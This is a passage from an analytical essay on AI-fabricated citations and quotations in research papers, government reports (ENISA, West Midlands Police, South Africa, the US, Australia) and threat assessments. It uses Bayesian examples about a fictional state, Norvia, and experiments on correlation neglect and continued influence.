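Publishers had corrected or retracted very few of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them by the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 papers on which they had acted. Many were only months old, and some publishers may not have known about the problem.

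Researchers disagree about how publishers should respond. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the false references and correct the rest. He thinks many papers with one or two false references contain honest mistakes by authors who didn't check a chatbot's output.

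An uncorrected reference can end up in the indexes that people use to check whether a work exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Sakai and colleagues found an entry there for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a paper at the 2024 ACL conference. No such paper appeared at the conference, but at least two later papers cite it. In all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, a growing share of references matched no real publication but already had a Google Scholar entry because other papers cited them.

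That measurement doesn't show how the references spread. Some authors probably copied them from earlier papers or from Google Scholar, since 72.6% of those who answered Xu and colleagues' survey said they mostly rely on its "Cite" button. Others may have received the same fabricated reference from the same model. Copying is easier to demonstrate when the title of a real paper is distorted. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a real paper on image recognition, in 16 papers, and suspect that it came from the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions.

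Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references his team found and that some appear in systematic reviews used in medical care, but he gives no count.

Bienz and colleagues also found a paper that cited a work that did not exist at the cited location. A document with the same title was on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. It had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The same profile later added about 40 similar papers. The date suggests that somebody made the document to support the citation, but Bienz and colleagues don't know who uploaded it or why.

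The last step, in which AI tools repeat published fabrications, is still mostly conjecture. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers train models on the same open-access papers, so future models may learn today's false references. Sakai and colleagues think AI agents that automatically take citations from Google Scholar or similar databases could spread false references faster. Both are plausible, but neither team measured how often they happen.

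The 26 models tested on biomedical references seldom repeated fabrications that were already in print, which is some evidence against the first. But those models had no web search. A tool that has it might find the Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts" and treat it as proof that the paper exists.

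## Fabricated sources in government reports and threat assessments

Nobody seems to have audited government documents for false references as extensively as research papers. The evidence consists of individual cases that somebody happened to notice, so it can show how false sources get into official work but not how often. Two of the cases involved threat assessments, one about hackers linked to Russia, China and other states, and the other about football supporters.

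### ENISA and the link to "APT29"

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the annual survey of hacking threats by the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly using public sources (Boutemeur, Lella et al., 2025). It found 46 state-aligned "intrusion sets" active in the EU, each a cluster of hacking activity that analysts trace to a single actor or campaign. Groups linked to Russia were the most active, followed by those linked to China and North Korea.

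In the survey, Boutemeur and colleagues also judged the intentions of Russian and Chinese groups. They thought the Russian groups had probably chosen their targets partly because of European support for Ukraine, and the Chinese groups were probably stealing data and intellectual property in line with Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's industrial plan.

In this survey, ENISA relies on national authorities and security companies it trusts, rather than its own judgment, to determine which country is behind an attack. It undertakes to reference them all, so anyone who wants to know why ENISA links an attack to Russia has to follow the footnote.

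Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, security researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, tried to do that with the survey and a second ENISA report. The magazine Der Spiegel published their findings, and heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* summarises the story. Many passages had seemed inconclusive to the researchers, and when they clicked on the sources, many links didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes, or about 5%, were incorrect. That report was probably the annual survey, because a journalist who posts as hatr and interviewed one of the researchers wrote that 5% of the survey's links were dead.

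The wording of some dead links' addresses made the researchers suspect AI rather than an ordinary cause, such as a website moving its pages. One link supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and had "APT29" in the address. Security companies name such groups independently, and Microsoft calls this one Midnight Blizzard. As hatr points out, Microsoft is strict about its names and has published an explanation of them, so it was unlikely ever to have had a page at that address. Dietrich told Der Spiegel that checking would have taken only one click.

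ENISA accepted responsibility for "deficiencies", blamed human error, and said it had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency’s AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, another summary of the Spiegel story, adds that ENISA believed the AI had accidentally altered the links and that the core content was still valid.

This explanation is plausible for the Microsoft link. ENISA's text calls the group APT29, so an AI tool tidying the text could have put that name into a working address and broken it. But a model could also have made up the whole address, and outsiders can't tell which happened without the earlier drafts. If ENISA is right, the dead link was a bibliographic error in a reference to a real page, not a fabricated reference. heise writes that officials admitted to numerous hallucinated sources, but in the words it quotes, ENISA admits to less.

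### What ENISA changed

No finding about a state actor seems to have changed. ENISA's change log for the annual survey has one entry for December 2025 and one for January 2026, and both read "References edited". The main figures on state-aligned activity, 46 intrusion sets and 7.2% of incidents, are the same as when the survey came out in October 2025.

The passage about APT29, which describes a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at several EU countries, the European Space Agency and NATO, also had other support. In the revised version, the address of the Microsoft page contains "midnight-blizzard", and the sentence that cites the page has three more footnotes, which link to two other security companies. A dead Microsoft link would have inconvenienced readers, but the claim would still have had sources.

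The second report, *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (Bakatsis, 2025), studied attacks on public administration. It counted 586 publicly reported incidents in 2024, linked about 2.5% of them to state groups, and described Russia and China as active in espionage. ENISA's web page for the study (ENISA, 2025) now has a notice, dated 9 January 2026, that a new version corrects "some broken links and typos". ENISA did not mention AI in the notice or the log, and it did not list the footnotes it had changed, so a reader who had relied on the first version would have to compare the two line by line.

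Some references in the revised survey still look wrong. One footnote is attached to a sentence about Operation Endgame, a police action against malware in May 2025, but gives the address of a news story about an arrest in Moldova over DoppelPaymer, a type of ransomware. A footnote about a Wi-Fi attack by APT28, another Russian group, gives the address of a German intelligence advisory that the survey cites elsewhere for North Korean IT workers seeking jobs in Europe. Judging by the addresses, both are quotation errors. People make such mistakes when they move or renumber footnotes, so neither is evidence of AI use. If the links work, Dietrich's one click would not expose these errors.

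ENISA (2025) had published its methodology in August, two months before the survey, and it already included a "Validate Sources" step. That step takes place during collection, before analysts process the material, so it would have come too early to catch any links that an AI tool altered during final editing. In its next annual survey, published in September 2026, ENISA (2026) stated that it had used AI only to help collect and process data, and that every reference was accessible at publication.

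### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv without any visiting supporters. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and other bodies advise on safety at sports grounds, had decided to keep them out on the recommendation of West Midlands Police.

The police were judging a group of fans, not a state, but the case is relevant because they had to predict what visitors from abroad would do, partly from reports of the fans' past behaviour. Official inquiries have also examined the evidence, giving the public far more detail than it usually gets about a foreign-policy assessment. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) is the main source for the sequence of events.

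| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October | West Midlands officers spoke to Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | Police briefed the advisory group on Amsterdam and the risk of disorder |
| 8 October | The police commander recommended that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 October | The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for keeping them out |
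| 10 October | The commander replied with claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decided on the ban |
| 23 October | Police submitted a longer document, which cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United |
| 24 October | The group met again, after the government had pressed for other options |

The West Ham match never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had made it up. Copilot had invented an event rather than a reference, but the police used it like a reference, as a record that readers could rely on.

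### The eight inaccuracies

Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the police's evidence for the home secretary and found eight inaccuracies in the document they had given the advisory group. Carey, in *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, lists five of them:

- Maccabi had played West Ham.
- Amsterdam had deployed more police officers than it really had. The document gave the number as 5,000, which the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". The commander's letter of 10 October had put it at 2,000.
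- Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli army.
- The fans had intentionally attacked Muslim communities.
- Several Dutch officers had been injured in the disorder.

The claims about Amsterdam mattered more than the false match, which got the most attention. The police had at first planned for away fans to attend, but their assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam had also come from a query to Copilot. Senior officers repeated these claims to the advisory group and later to Parliament.

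Officers told the committee that 500–600 Maccabi fans had targeted local communities and that fans had thrown people into the river. The Dutch police denied both claims and pointed out that the disturbances happened in the city centre, not in neighbourhoods where many Muslims live. The mayor of Amsterdam and the Dutch justice inspectorate had published accounts that broadly agreed with the Dutch police. In these accounts, some Maccabi fans first caused disorder, including tearing down two Palestinian flags and hitting taxis with belts, and some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. The inspectorate's report came out in May 2025, five months before the ban.

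At least one influential remark was real. Dutch officers confirmed saying that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, but told the committee that they had meant the confrontation between fans and locals, not only the fans' behaviour. Without that context, the remark made the fans appear solely responsible. It is hard to establish exactly what the two forces said to each other because a West Midlands officer's handwritten notes of the conversation were destroyed.

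### The denials that AI was involved

On 1 December 2025, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He said it had come from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and had traced the error to a Google search.

Six days later Guildford wrote to the committee that Copilot had produced the match after all. According to Carey, Guildford said he had learned this only the previous Friday. The force had discovered it while answering questions from Cooke's inspectorate. The committee later saw evidence that the officer's use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford had not initially known about it.

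The committee concluded that the chief constable had not misled it on purpose. But others in the force knew about Copilot by the time he gave evidence on 6 January, and the MPs had asked him about AI a month earlier, so they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. In a news report, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, Jacques (2026) writes that the chief constable himself had compiled the false intelligence with AI, but the committee's account contradicts this.

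### How much weight the false match carried

The West Ham match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the document of 23 October, a week after the advisory group's decision. At most it helped to keep the ban in place when the group met again on 24 October. Cooke found that the decision of 16 October rested on two spoken briefings, which he considered "not materially inaccurate" apart from one discrepancy.

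The AI-generated claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss, because the police sent some of them to the advisory group six days before it decided. By then, the force preferred a ban, and the group's chair had asked for reasons to support it. According to Jacques, Cooke thought the commanders would nevertheless have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose their recommendation. If an officer consulted Copilot before the first briefing, its answers could have shaped the force's preference from the start. Neither the committee's report nor the published summaries of Cooke's review give the date of the query.

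Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, and the committee agreed. On this view, officers who were already inclined to believe that Maccabi's fans were unusually dangerous did not check the material they got from Copilot.

The police also had evidence that did not depend on AI. In early September they had received intelligence that people in Birmingham might attack the visiting Maccabi supporters, and that some local people had called on others to "arm themselves". Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk. The police could have argued for a ban to protect the supporters, and the advisory group might have agreed. Instead, officers emphasised the danger from the supporters and played down the danger to them. The false evidence may therefore have changed the stated reason for the ban more than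 the outcome, though there is no way to test this.

### Who had a chance to check

A search of West Ham's past fixtures would have shown that the match never took place. The claims about Amsterdam took more work to check, but the Dutch reports were available and the Dutch police could answer questions.

The advisory group had the best opportunity to test the police's claims. Its chair asked for a clearer rationale, but the group accepted the police's answer without testing it. The committee thought that such groups were not equipped to challenge the police in a politically sensitive case. The group asked for more justification after hearing the recommendation, which gave the police a reason to look for supporting evidence, and each new document contained stronger claims.

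The UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, also reviewed the force's work. Its review is dated 21 October, two days before the document with the false match. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted that intelligence.

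The errors came to light only after outsiders asked questions. The Sunday Times reported on 22 November, after the match, that the Dutch police disputed the force's account. Guildford later retired, and the police complaints watchdog is investigating the officers involved.

An analyst studying a foreign government would usually find comparable claims harder to check. The West Midlands officers could phone a friendly police force that had been at the scene, and several public inquiries had already described the events. Norvia's government would not tell a rival's analysts what Dreve had meant at a private dinner, and it might lie if it did. But foreign-policy analysts often have more time than the police had before a football match, and some work in agencies with specialist reviewers.

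### South Africa, the United States and Australia

At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft national AI policy were fictitious. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that the Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026 and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Journalists at News24 then looked up the references. Editors at three journals, including the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, confirmed that their journals had never published the cited articles.

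The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 27 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he promised consequences for those responsible. He also said the failure was not "a mere technical issue". The government planned to revise and republish the policy.

Accounts of the case differ. The Next Web describes invented articles in real journals, while Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, says News24 found that several of the journals were also fictitious. Each description could be true of some of the references, but the editors' replies show that at least three of the journals exist. Rest of World attributes the count of six to a letter from the campaign group Article One.

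In May 2025 the US government published a report on children's health as part of its "Make America Healthy Again" programme. Some of the studies it cited did not exist. It listed others with the wrong authors or journals, and it drew false conclusions from some real studies. The Washington Post found that dozens of footnotes contained a tag that ChatGPT can leave in web addresses. The tag suggests that someone used ChatGPT to find or format a source, but the source may still be real.

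Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called the errors "formatting issues", and the government put out a corrected version within hours. That label may fit a misplaced tag, but it doesn't fit a citation to a nonexistent study, because someone then has to decide whether the claim still has any support. A few hours is very little time to do that across a whole report.

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The Australian Financial Review reported in August 2025 that academics suspected the report contained fake references and made-up quotes. Deloitte confirmed the next month that generative AI had introduced errors into footnotes and the reference list. It issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

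The Australian case is the closest of the three to the problem with Dreve's speech because it involved invented quotations. A made-up quotation can supply a claim, whereas a fake reference lends support to one the author has already made. Rest of World also reports fake citations in a 526-page healthcare report that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected those too.

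### Where the checks failed

Most of these documents were approved at several levels, but the people who approved them seem to have read the arguments without checking the sources. South Africa's draft went through civil servants, public consultations and the Cabinet. Ministers do not normally look up journal articles, and they probably assumed that someone more junior had. The Australian department had even less reason to check every footnote, because it was paying a large firm for the work.

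A small random check would probably have caught the problem in two of the cases. Of ENISA's 492 footnotes, 26 were incorrect, so checking 20 at random would have had about a two in three chance of finding at least one bad footnote. Checking ten of South Africa's 67 references would have had nearly the same chance of finding one of the six. This kind of check is much less likely to catch a document with a single false source.

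Journalists, academics or official inquiries brought all of these errors to public attention. This doesn't show that internal reviewers are useless, because the public never hears about the false references they remove before publication. The known cases also involve documents that many people wanted to read. An obscure technical report with the same errors might never attract an outside reader who checks the links.

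Officials mostly corrected the references and left the conclusions alone. That is reasonable if other evidence supports the conclusion, as it did for ENISA's claim about APT29. It is less reassuring if officials merely replaced a nonexistent study with a real one that seemed to fit, because that means choosing evidence to suit the claim. Published corrections rarely contain enough detail to tell which happened. South Africa went furthest by withdrawing its whole draft, but it did so because the draft's credibility had been damaged, not because anyone had shown that a particular proposal depended on a false source.

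Courts can sometimes undo the effect of fabricated citations. George mentions a US case in which an appeals court overturned a judge's order that relied on nonexistent precedents. She argues that a threat assessment has no such safeguard if a government acts on it immediately. In the Birmingham case, too, the match had taken place before the public learned that the evidence for the ban was wrong.

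No comparable case from a defence ministry, intelligence agency or foreign ministry appears to have become public, although ENISA's survey comes closest because it assesses groups working for foreign states. But according to George, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA built for work with public sources, and the CIA's chief technology officer has warned that current models still hallucinate. Colleagues with the right clearance can check an analyst's sources, but Dietrich, News24 and the Australian academics could not have checked the footnotes of a classified report.

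## How a false source changes an estimate of a rival's intentions

A false source affects a threat assessment only if it changes someone's judgment. Probability theory gives a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a judgment, and psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people depart from it. None of the experiments below tested intelligence analysts or used a quotation invented by a language model, so they support this last step of the argument only indirectly.

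### One quotation, counted once and three times

Suppose an analyst in a neighbouring country has to judge whether Norvia seeks decisive superiority in AI, a lead big enough to dictate terms to everyone else. She puts the chance at 20% (all numbers in this example are illustrative). Then she reads that Dreve said, "The first country to reach AGI will write the rules for the rest."

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false:

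odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the analyst thinks a statement this hostile has a probability of 0.3 if Norvia seeks superiority and 0.1 if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3. Multiplying her starting odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 by 3 gives new odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

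She then finds the sentence in three think-tank reports. If they contained separate evidence, such as similar remarks by three officials who hadn't coordinated, she could multiply her odds by 3 for each report. Her odds would be 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, and her estimate would rise to 87%. But if all three reports took the sentence from one newspaper story, the second and third add no evidence about Norvia, and her estimate should stay at 43%.

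Both calculations assume that Dreve said it. Suppose there is also a 0.2 chance, whatever Norvia wants, that the quotation appears even though nobody said it. The probability of seeing it is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if Norvia seeks superiority and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 if it doesn't. The ratio falls to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and the estimate falls to 29%.

A chance of 0.2 is pessimistic, since it implies that nearly 60% of the similar quotations the analyst sees are false. If the chance were 0.02, about one in eight would be false and the estimate would be 40%, close to the original 43%. So suspecting quotations in general should not change her estimate much unless false ones are common. In this example, counting copies as separate evidence distorts the estimate far more.

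### Mistaking copies for confirmation

Economists call the failure to allow for shared sources "correlation neglect". Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by paying people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was noisy but right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three reports, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

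The second group knew how the reports worked and could recover the hidden numbers by doubling each report and subtracting A's estimate. In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives 9.88, which is higher because A's estimate of 12 went into every number. In a 2013 version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann report that the median guess in this round was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

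Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the overlap between reports, to 1, for someone who ignored it. In the published experiment, which had 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without them. Tripling the potential reward barely changed the result (0.65). In a market version, where participants traded on their estimates and learned the true answer after every round, the median was 0.69. When the researchers made the task simpler, the median fell to 0.00. An analyst might therefore discount three reports that plainly cite one another and still be misled by 30 whose overlap is harder to see because their footnotes cite different documents.

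The 2013 version also includes a test with real newspaper articles, in which 284 people estimated Germany's economic growth for 2012. Some read only about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read that one of those institutes had forecast 1.3%, a figure the joint forecast already took into account. The extra article influenced people's estimates even though the article on the joint forecast named all the institutes.

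Copying a quotation is a simpler overlap than averaging two numbers, and readers can correct for it without arithmetic. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested a case closer to copying in *The Illusion of Consensus*. In their study, 240 American adults read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, a second read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

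Compared with one article, four articles raised agreement by 15 points when each had a different expert and by 13 points when all had the same expert. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 80 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest tendency to give a repeated source less weight. Participants had noticed the sources, since they picked them out of a list far better than chance.

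Yousif and colleagues tested whether participants trusted the repeated source because four journalists who choose the same expert may each have checked that expert's credentials. They replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, whose writers could not have verified much, and put the same six facts in every supportive essay. Repeating one source still raised agreement by 11 points, compared with 12 for separate sources. In another experiment, the pattern persisted even among people who had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable. Participants did discount repetition when the question was about something a person could directly witness.

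Professionals have made similar mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that investigated the error, criticised the short articles that the president receives each morning. It found that "a daily drumbeat of reports" on one topic seemed to confirm a claim even when every report came from the same source. Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

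The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger also seemed to have several sources. In a commentary on the Senate's investigation, the political news site Talking Points Memo argues that many of the intelligence agencies' reports could be traced to the same forged documents, much as many "core interest" reports could be traced to one newspaper article.

### After a correction

If the analyst learns that someone invented Dreve's sentence, she should disregard it and return her estimate to 20%. This is harder if she has counted three reports as separate evidence. If one think tank withdraws the quotation and the other two leave it in place, she removes one factor of 3 and lowers her estimate from 87% to 69%, although the two remaining reports depend on the same false sentence.

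Even after a complete correction, people may still rely to some extent on information they have learned is false. Psychologists call this "continued influence". *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that there was no evidence against the company. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility.

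On average, misinformation that has been corrected has only a small effect on people's later judgments. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of 0.05 between the two, just large enough to be statistically significant. But corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. All three conditions are likely to hold for a quotation that several think tanks have copied. Corrections worked better when the original source issued them, so a think tank that withdraws its own quotation may do more good than an outside critic.

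Laboratory results may also overstate how well corrections work in ordinary life. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), an earlier analysis of 65 correction studies, found a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and believing a claim less when researchers had made up the claim for the experiment, compared with 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation. Corrections about politics (0.15) also worked less well than corrections about health (0.27).

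Some continued influence is reasonable. If Norvia's government denies the quotation and the newspaper stands by it, the analyst has grounds to keep part of her suspicion, because a government with hostile plans would also deny it. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) argues that it is rational to keep using a claim when the person retracting it is less credible than the person who made it. Studies that ask people to react to news stories often can't distinguish this caution from a reasoning error.

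Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, used a game in which they knew exactly how much each piece of information should change a participant's estimate. A box held one "truth ball", either blue or yellow, and several "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. Participants saw the colours of balls drawn from the box, but not whether each was the truth ball or noise, and estimated the chance that the truth ball was blue. They then either saw another draw or learned that an earlier ball had been noise, which amounts to a retraction.

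In this game, learning that a blue ball was noise should change the estimate exactly as much as drawing a new yellow ball. Participants changed their estimates about 50% less after the retraction than after a new yellow ball. They also took longer and made more errors. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that retractions are harder to process because they have no meaning on their own, so people have to work out what they would have believed without the retracted evidence. Retractions of the latest draw worked better, probably because participants could go back to their previous answer.

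If the analyst likewise undid only half the change, she would stay at about 31% after a single quotation and at about 54% after three copies. The game leaves out the memory, politics and trust involved in real retractions, so these figures show only the scale of the problem. The finding about recent draws suggests that she would do better if she had written down her estimate and her reasons for it before the quotation arrived.

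AI-generated evidence can influence people even when they have been warned about it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a fake video in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe, then asked whether he was guilty, on a scale from −3 to 3. In their second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who received no warning, 0.62 among people who first read that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a comparison group that saw a version in which noise covered the confession. The warning therefore removed roughly 60% of the video's effect.

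The groups in that experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may have affected the answers. The official existed only in the story, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the plot. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), negative misinformation strongly affected impressions of a person, but only one of three experiments found any remaining influence after a retraction, and it was small. Continued influence after a correction is best treated as a risk that depends on the circumstances.

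Institutions can also reverse a judgment about another state when documents that supported it prove false. The CIA recalled its three original reports in early April 2003 after deciding that the Niger documents were forgeries, according to *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005), a blog post that appears to reproduce an official account. In June the agency told its director that it no longer had "sufficient other reporting to conclude that Iraq pursued uranium from abroad". People, not AI, had forged the documents, and the recall came after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

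Another false source stayed in use because nobody had withdrawn its reports. The WMD Commission found that information from a known fabricator entered the agencies' main estimate of October 2002. It also entered Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, almost a year after officials had discredited the source. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had sent out the original report, failed to make sure that others stopped using it. Analysts who never learn of a correction will keep using the false report, however well they reason.

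### Why an expected quotation gets less checking

Analysts can reasonably find a quotation more believable when it fits what they already know. In the example with a 0.2 chance of a false quotation, 60% of the quotations that appear would be genuine if Norvia seeks superiority (0.3 out of 0.5), but only 33% if it doesn't (0.1 out of 0.3). An analyst who already believes Norvia seeks superiority therefore has some reason to trust Dreve's sentence and may see little point in looking for the transcript.

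If she then accepts the sentence as genuine because it fits her opinion, and uses the full ratio of 3 to strengthen that opinion, she wrongly counts her opinion twice. The correct ratio is still about 1.7, whatever she believed at the start, until she has independent evidence that Dreve said it.

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that people fit new information into their existing beliefs and tend "to perceive what they expect to be there", as quoted in a review in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. He considered some of this rational, since no one could interpret a foreign government's actions without prior ideas about how it behaves. It becomes confirmation bias when those ideas also determine which evidence people check carefully.

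In the Iraq inquiry, the commission concluded that analysts gave Curveball's reports too much weight because his stories matched what they already believed. Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden programmes in the past, so the commissioners thought it reasonable to suspect that it still had some. But analysts came to presume that it did, and they began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, most agencies treated the explanation as a cover story for a nuclear programme. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

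Under Bayes' rule, if an admission by Dreve would make Norvian ambition more likely, the absence of an admission must make it less likely. The change may be tiny because ambitious governments rarely confess. But an analyst who counts threats as proof of hostility and reassurances as proof of deception holds a belief that no statement could weaken.

Clark and Lewandowsky cite evidence that people are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with what it says, and the inspectorate found confirmation bias in the West Midlands case. Language models may add to the problem because they produce likely continuations of existing text. If most articles describe Norvia as ambitious, an invented quotation from Dreve will probably sound ambitious too. Analysts would then mistake a summary of prevailing opinion for new evidence supporting it. No published study seems to have measured how closely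 invented political quotations match prevailing opinion, so this is an inference from how the models work.

### False reassurance

An invented quotation can also make a rival look safer than it is. Suppose a model attributes to Dreve a promise to share every advance in AI with Norvia's neighbours, and a government that seeks superiority is a third as likely to make such a promise as one that does not. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the analyst's estimate that Norvia seeks superiority falls from 20% to 8%. If the analyst counted three copies of the quotation as independent evidence, the estimate would fall below 1%. Few people would check such a quotation if the prevailing view of Norvia were already favourable.

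Yarhi-Milo found that in several important instances, British leaders gave Hitler's assurances more weight than Nazi Germany's record of aggressive actions. Hitler did make these assurances, unlike the statements in a fabricated source, but he didn't mean them. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, discounted many of Germany's aggressive actions. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official who had distrusted Germany from the start, saw the same actions as evidence of hostile plans. Henderson would probably have been more likely than Vansittart to believe a fabricated promise of peace, and less likely to believe a fabricated threat.

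People who fear fabrication may dismiss evidence of a real threat as fake, which can falsely reassure them even when no source is fabricated. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some participants a genuine recording of their actor playing the corrupt official. Participants who received no warning rated his guilt at 2.18 on average. The average was 1.29 among those first told, wrongly, that the recording was a deepfake, and 1.49 among those given only a general warning that deepfakes exist. If Dreve did make the remark about AGI, an analyst who dismissed it as a chatbot's invention would lose real evidence.

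### The cheap-talk objection

A sceptic could argue that one false quotation can't do much harm, because Dreve's remark is non-binding talk that competent analysts ignore. The two probabilities in the example would then be about 0.3 each, so their ratio would be 1 and even a hundred copies of the quotation would leave the estimate at 20%. On this view, serious assessments rest on capabilities, conduct and secret reporting, none of which depends on what Dreve said at a conference.

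This is a good objection, and it applies to the intelligence services in Yarhi-Milo's cases, which relied mainly on counts of weapons. An agency that works this way and has good information about Norvia's armed forces should be hard to mislead with a quotation.

Having plenty of evidence also limits the damage when analysts do take statements seriously. The table starts with four different estimates and applies the illustrative ratio of 3 to each.

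| Estimate before the quotation | After counting it once | After counting three copies as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 36% |
| 20% | 43% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |
| 95% | 98% | nearly 100% |

If years of inspections and secret reporting have brought the estimate down to 2%, a single false quotation adds only four percentage points. It has much more effect when analysts are unsure, which is also when they are most likely to look for statements that might settle the question. If analysts treat three copies of the quotation as independent, the copies can distort the estimate even when the earlier evidence is strong.

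Evidence of capabilities can mislead analysts too. In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The main error about Iraq's nuclear programme also came from real hardware, the aluminium tubes, so exposing the Niger forgeries earlier might not have changed the overall conclusion. Focusing on equipment protects an assessment from false quotations, but analysts still have to decide what the equipment is for.

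That decision can let a quotation influence the estimate again. Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates of future Soviet forces included assumptions about Soviet intentions, and that analysts then used the estimates to infer those intentions. In the same way, an analyst who believes Dreve's sentence may assume that Norvia's new data centres will serve its army and count them as military capabilities. The analyst may then cite them as evidence of hostile plans in a final assessment that might not mention Dreve.

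Forgers can fake evidence of what a rival has done as well as what it has said. The Niger documents purported to show a contract for uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) reports that the commission called them "transparently forged documents", with flaws in the letterhead and forged signatures. They still supported an intelligence judgment because the agencies had not checked their authenticity in time. A contract invented by a language model could also support such a judgment.

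The objection is weakest when evidence is sparse. After weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998, US intelligence obtained very little new information, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The exceptions included reports from Iraq's foreign minister, whom the CIA had recruited, and several Iraqi scientists, who all denied that the weapons existed. On the other side were exiles' claims and the Niger forgeries. With so few sources, each false one made up a large part of the evidence, though analysts also had true reports that should have made them doubt it.

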